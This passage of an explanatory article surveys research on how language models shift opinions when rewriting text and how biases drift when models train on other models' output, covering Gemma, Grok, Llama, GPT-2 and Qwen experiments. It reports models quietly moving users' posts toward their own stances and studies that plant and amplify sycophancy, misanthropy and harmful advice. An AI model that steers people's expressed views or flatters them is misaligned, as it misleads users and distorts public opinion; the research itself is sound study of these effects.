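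All the models shifted opinions in a consistent direction on at least some topics. Google's Gemma 3, for example, moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. A model's shift correlated moderately (0.41) with the opinion it gave when asked directly. On atheism, however, the models gave favourable opinions but tended to move posts against it. A model's stated opinion is therefore an unreliable predictor of how it will change other people's writing.

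The researchers then built a mathematical model of how these shifts spread. At each step, people form a new opinion by combining the one they began with and the opinions they see in their neighbours' posts. The weight λ, called stubbornness, sets how much the original opinion counts:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' opinions, as edited

The simplest version of the edit pulls every opinion towards a fixed point ν, with m showing how much of the original opinion survives:

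edited opinion = m × opinion + (1 − m) × ν

In effect, everyone gains an invisible neighbour whose opinion is always ν. If all users are equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the long-run shift in the average opinion is

long-run shift = one-off shift × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The one-off shift is the change a single edit makes to the population's original opinions. Suppose the average opinion on closing the paper mill is 0.40, stubbornness is 0.2, and the model's edit gives 90% weight to each opinion and 10% to 0.80. One edit moves the average to 0.44. Repeated exchange multiplies that shift by 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.9, so the average settles at 0.51. A town that leaned slightly against closure now leans slightly in favour, even though each edit was small.

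Stubbornness limits the effect. If people give at least half the weight to their original opinions, the long-run shift is smaller than a single edit would produce. As stubbornness approaches zero, everyone's final opinion approaches ν regardless of where it started, as happens to texts in a frozen chain. People with some stubbornness keep reintroducing their original views, much as fresh human text reintroduces human views into training data.

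Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the model by simulating a Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million connections. They replaced the simple edit with one estimated from changes Gemma actually made to posts, and assumed that 60% of users let Gemma edit everything they wrote. On abortion, the average opinion always moved towards support, the direction of Gemma's bias. The shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, and it was strongest when opinion was almost evenly divided and Gemma favoured the smaller side.

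The 8.9 ratio is the largest across the settings they tried, not a typical one. The edits and the network connections were real, but the people were simulated. The model assumes that readers never learn to discount the tone of a polished post, and that users let the tool rewrite every opinion they express. The effect would be smaller if users rejected edits that misstated their views. Earlier experiments with people support the basic opinion model, but not yet this addition to it.

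The researchers separately tested a feature on X in which Grok explains other people's posts. They used the published prompt on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing abortion, and another model judged the stance of the 1,170 claims in Grok's explanations. On posts supporting abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims agreed with the post and 10% opposed it. On posts opposing abortion, most claims agreed with the post and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated measurements, Grok's claims were 24 percentage points more likely to agree with a post opposing abortion than with one supporting abortion rights.

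The researchers then removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time. When they removed the one asking for truthful and "based" insights (slang for boldly unconventional) that challenge mainstream narratives, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That guideline doesn't mention abortion, but adding it increased the claims opposing abortion and reduced both the neutral claims and those supporting abortion rights. In this case, the company's prompt influenced the direction of the explanations more than the model's training did.

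## When rewritten text becomes training data

A frozen chain changes texts but not the model that rewrites them. Outside the laboratory, some rewritten texts end up on the web, and developers collect them to train the next model, which may rewrite differently. In the first worked example, the rewriter made a neutral text condemning with probability 0.02, and its chains settled with 17% of texts condemning. If each new model learned from milder text and that probability fell by a fifth each time, the fifth successor's chains would settle with 6% of texts condemning.

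Researchers first studied this loop for its effect on quality. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse in *Nature* as the loss of rare content and variety when developers repeatedly train models on model output. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported that models avoided collapse if each generation trained on the original human text and all model output so far. Researchers have since studied which content changes and in what direction, which anyone using a frozen chain to forecast the loop also needs to know.

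### Training as iterated learning

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), Ren, Guo and colleagues were the first to formally connect iterated learning with training language models on other models' output. They treat each generation of models as a learner that imitates its predecessor's output, tries out what it has learned on some task, and produces data for its successor. A language model's prior comes from its architecture, its pretraining text and any later tuning. On this view, a sequence of models should drift towards the prior they share, as Griffiths and Kalish proved for idealised learners.

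Ren and colleagues studied learners who always adopt the most probable hypothesis. They concluded that after enough generations every learner holds the same hypothesis, one that the prior favours over its close rivals, so a slight initial preference eventually excludes the alternatives. If the task in the middle rules out some hypotheses, the chain settles on a favoured one among those that remain.

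Chains don't always follow this pattern. The maximising learners in the earlier moral example kept switching beliefs and spent two-thirds of their time on the one their prior disfavoured. Ren and colleagues also argue, but don't prove, that the theory applies to real training. They point out that all the usual training methods make a model more likely to produce its predecessor's text, which should favour hypotheses that could have generated that text. They also assume that every generation starts with the same knowledge, but successive commercial models often don't, because developers change the architecture and the pretraining data.

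Even if the theory holds, the two kinds of chain may not share a prior. A frozen chain shows a model's biases under an instruction such as "rephrase this". A model in training receives no such instruction, and its biases affect which features of the data it learns easily and which it fails to learn.

### Ten generations of Llama and Mistral

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested the theory on models whose weights do change. They used two open models from 2023, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and began with 50,000 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They fine-tuned a model (that is, briefly trained it further) on these passages. The model then wrote 50,000 new passages from short openings, and they trained the next model on those. They repeated this for ten generations, with five runs of each condition.

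Each generation started from the same base model, so only the data carried over. They all therefore share a prior, as required, which makes this design the closest retraining counterpart to a frozen chain.

Rare forms disappeared first. Guo and colleagues tracked 50 grammatical constructions, such as passives and rhetorical questions, and sorted them by frequency. After ten generations of LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. The relation between frequency and loss closely matched a published curve for people (R² = 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit). Verbs showed the same pattern. Models were writing "wringed" for "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. The human curve came from earlier research on a different task, so the match is only in the shape of the loss and doesn't show that people would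 have lost the same constructions.

Compositional structure, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar forms, rose from a score of 0.41 at the start to 0.47 in the third generation, then fell to 0.31 in the tenth. Guo and colleagues attribute the rise to pressure towards a simpler, more learnable language, and the fall to the lack of any reward for conveying information. The rise might instead have come from training that cleaned up messy human text, so they repeated the experiment with artificial, perfectly regular passages. The score still rose, though only from 0.52 to 0.54, before dropping to 0.33. The two runs ended with similar scores, as expected if both were drifting towards a shared prior.

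They then filtered the text between generations. In one condition, a larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it was consistent and whether it summarised well, and they kept the best 70%. In another, they kept a random 70%. Compositional structure ended at 0.48 with the scoring filter and at 0.33 with the random one, which was almost as low as with no filter.

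Guo and colleagues did not score moral content, but their findings about language may still bear on it. Constructions that depend on context or the speaker's intention disappeared after 4.2 generations on average, and purely grammatical patterns after 8.7. The first group includes rhetorical questions ("How could the council look away?") and clefts ("It was the council that let this happen"), which writers often use to blame someone. Rewriting could therefore weaken an accusation but keep the facts behind it. Rare moral framings might also disappear before common ones. Disgust faded from Ghafouri and Ferrara's frozen chains, although one post isn't enough to tell whether rarity was the cause.

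The filter is less likely to prevent drift in moral framing than in grammar. A passage saying that a writer feels betrayed can pass all three tests as easily as one saying that the employer betrayed the writer. To preserve the accusation, the filter would have to favor passages that contain it.

### Opinions and values across retraining rounds

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, ran the most direct test of values. They fine-tuned a model to show one of seven traits, including misanthropy, sycophancy, a tendency to give harmful advice, and "bliss", a mystical effusiveness like that in conversations between copies of Claude. They then had the model answer questions about personal dilemmas, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the answers, and repeated the process with each new model. A judge model scored each trait from 1 to 100.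 They counted a trait as amplified if, from the fourth cycle onwards, its score was ever at least 15 points higher than in the first fine-tuned model.

Traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough training examples, bliss persisted for at least 20 cycles without growing. Amplification was rare, and small changes in the setup could prevent it. A superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples but almost vanished within six cycles when it had trained on 26. When only the random choices in later cycles were changed, the growth recurred in none of ten attempts for optimism and five of ten for sycophancy. When models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, traits grew in 12 of 270 runs. Growth in these experiments usually came with a loss of coherence, and in one case the model ended up replying almost entirely in emojis.

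This is consistent with Ren and colleagues' prediction that traits the base model already favours will grow. Roe and colleagues planted traits, and a planted trait should fade if the base model disfavours it. Larger training sets preserved traits for longer, which fits Griffiths and Kalish's finding that more examples slow a chain without changing its endpoint. Twenty cycles may be too few to distinguish a stable trait from one that fades very slowly. The experiments also used only 12 test questions per trait and far less text than pretraining does.

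Political slant has moved in different directions in different experiments. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then trained it for ten rounds on articles it had written. After the model had trained only on the news articles, a classifier labelled 53.7% of its output right-leaning, and this share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth round. Centrist articles stayed at around 35%, so left-leaning ones nearly disappeared.

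In one article, about Donald Trump's immigration policy, the moral framing changed when the models replaced "undocumented immigrants" with "illegal immigrants". This change began with the model trained only on human articles, so training on model output can't have caused it. By the fourth round, the text was praising Trump as "a man of action". The models always picked the most probable next word, which encourages repetition, and by the tenth round the text was largely incoherent. A classifier trained on human journalism may not be reliable on such text.

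Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, found movement towards the centre instead. They started with five mixtures of tweets by US senators, ranging from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing, and followed each over 20 generations. In each generation, they fine-tuned a fresh small model on a growing pool of human and generated tweets. Neutral tweets became more common and extreme ones rarer on both sides. Three of the researchers had also worked on the telephone-game chains.

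The average lean weakened when it started out strong, grew stronger when it started moderately left, and switched to the left when it started moderately right. Kovač and colleagues treat these as separate regimes, but a single attractor slightly left of centre would produce all three. They also found that the properties of text from one source, such as Reddit, rarely affected how generated text changed in another, such as Wikipedia. A loop that softens news articles might therefore leave other kinds of writing unaffected.

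Bias can also grow without obvious damage to the model. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 human biographies and then on biographies that it had generated. They scored how unevenly it identified the professions of men and women. The score was 13.2 after the human text and, across the four versions of the experiment, between 15.8 and 17.5 after one round of generated text. In most versions, the model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

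Later rounds were less consistent. When the model was given a human-written opening, continuing from the previous round's weights ended in a larger gap (19.4) than restarting each time (17.9). When it wrote whole biographies from a few examples, continuing ended in a smaller gap (13.5) than restarting (18.9), but the continued model also lost much of its general knowledge, so its small gap is little evidence of fairness. Stereotypes differ from moral framings, but an ordinary quality check could miss a loss of condemnation in the same way.

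### Fresh human text

People keep writing, so a real training set never consists only of model output. The first worked example can include this. Let m be the fraction of each round's text that is new human writing, half of it condemning. The remainder is text that the model has rewritten from the previous round. If x is the condemning share now, the next share is

(1 − m) × (0.02 + 0.88x) + 0.5m

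The table shows where this settles for that model and for one whose two probabilities are a tenth as large.

| Fresh human text per round | Long-run condemning share, original model | Long-run condemning share, slower model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 17% |
| 1% | 19% | 32% |
| 10% | 33% | 47% |
| 50% | 46% | 50% |

Without human text, the two models reach the same endpoint. With 10% human text, they end up 14 points apart, because a model that changes little at each step can't undo much of what people add. A frozen chain's endpoint therefore shows which way the loop will drift, but not how far. To estimate the distance, a researcher also needs to know how fast the chain moves and what proportion of the text is human-written.

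Keeping old text also slows the drift. Suppose the loop starts with one batch of human writing, half of it condemning, and each round adds an equal batch of rewritten text without discarding anything. After ten rounds, 43% of the collection is condemning text, compared with 26% if each batch replaces the last. After a hundred rounds, the share is still 37%. It continues to fall toward 17%, but extremely slowly.

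Wang, Wu and colleagues tried both remedies with GPT-2. Including 10% real articles in every round brought the right-leaning share down to 41.9% by the tenth, and keeping all the earlier data brought it down to 42.7%. A second experiment started with only centrist articles. The centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even with 10% real articles in each round, which they count as a failure of the remedy. But the real articles were all centrist too, and adding human writing pulls a model toward the balance of whatever writing developers choose to include.

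The formula probably understates the effect of modest amounts of model text. In Kovač and colleagues' experiments on one set of Twitter posts, quality and diversity barely changed when a sixteenth of the added text was synthetic. The losses grew as that share rose, then levelled off once it reached half. The formula has no such plateau, and it predicts little change at one half.

It also assumes that people's own writing doesn't change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them in conversation, and then learn from the result. As evidence, it reports sudden and lasting drops in diversity after new GPT versions came out. If human writing moved halfway towards the mixture around it, 10% fresh text would hold the condemning share at 27% instead of 33%.

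### Choosing what to publish

A plain frozen chain passes on every text, whereas editors reject drafts, platforms rank posts and developers filter their data. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, separates the effects of such choices from those of chance. Riis uses "drift" as geneticists do, for random change in a finite sample. If a form has frequency p and the next batch contains M independent draws, the chance that the form is missing is

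(1 − p)^M

A moral framing that appears in one text in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 1,000 texts, and a 0.7% chance of being absent from a batch of 5,000. Its frequency doesn't change on average, so a framing can be lost this way without any bias against it. In Riis's simplest model, a missing form never returns, but a real language model could still produce it from its pretraining.

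Selection can easily outweigh a steady bias in rewriting. Suppose that, in the worked example, editors are 1.2 times as likely to publish a condemning text as a neutral one, and the next round starts from what they publish. The condemning share then settles at 55%, compared with 17% without selection. In each round, rewriting lowers the share to 50% and the editors' preference raises it back to 55%. If editors are twice as likely to publish condemning texts, the share settles at 89%. Outrage could therefore spread through a system even if every model in it removes outrage when run alone as a frozen chain.

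Riis proves a related result for simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. If agents publish whatever they generate, the shared text loses any structure that these models can't reproduce, but deeper structure can last if the publishing rule rewards quality or correctness. Guo and colleagues' filtering results are consistent with this. Correctness is easy to define for a proof or a computer program, but Riis warns that filters on open-ended prose may simply reinforce existing social and editorial tastes.

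Users also influence which text becomes training data. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues describe how a model that serves one group badly may receive fewer queries from that group, leaving less of its data for the next model. Similarly, people who find that a model flattens their moral language might stop using it.

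### Retuning by developers

Developers also adjust models after pretraining, often by rewarding answers that people prefer. Roe and colleagues reliably saw traits grow only in this setting. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. The preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, as if users always liked the newest version best.

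When each cycle continued from the previous model's weights, optimism and bliss grew stronger in most settings, sometimes to an extreme. The models stayed fairly coherent, although their sentences became shorter. The growth almost entirely disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model. The theory predicts that chains return to a prior that their models share. The models share a prior only when each cycle restarts, so the prediction doesn't apply to a model that developers keep updating.

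Some of this growth comes from the experiment's design, which rewards the model in every cycle for moving further from the original. Real users might tire of a trait as it became extreme, and developers might notice and reverse it. *Value Drifts* (2025) traces such changes in small Llama and Qwen models under three preference-training methods and examines how each method's settings alter the share of supportive answers on particular topics. Developers can therefore shift a model's stances without training it on rewritten news.

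Roe and colleagues advise companies that keep updating their models to watch for undesirable traits that human raters may like, such as exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, asking the model to write for a human reader turned many anxious posts and some angry ones hopeful. If users rate such rewrites highly and developers keep training on those ratings, later models could soften anger much more than one would predict from a chain that uses only the current model.
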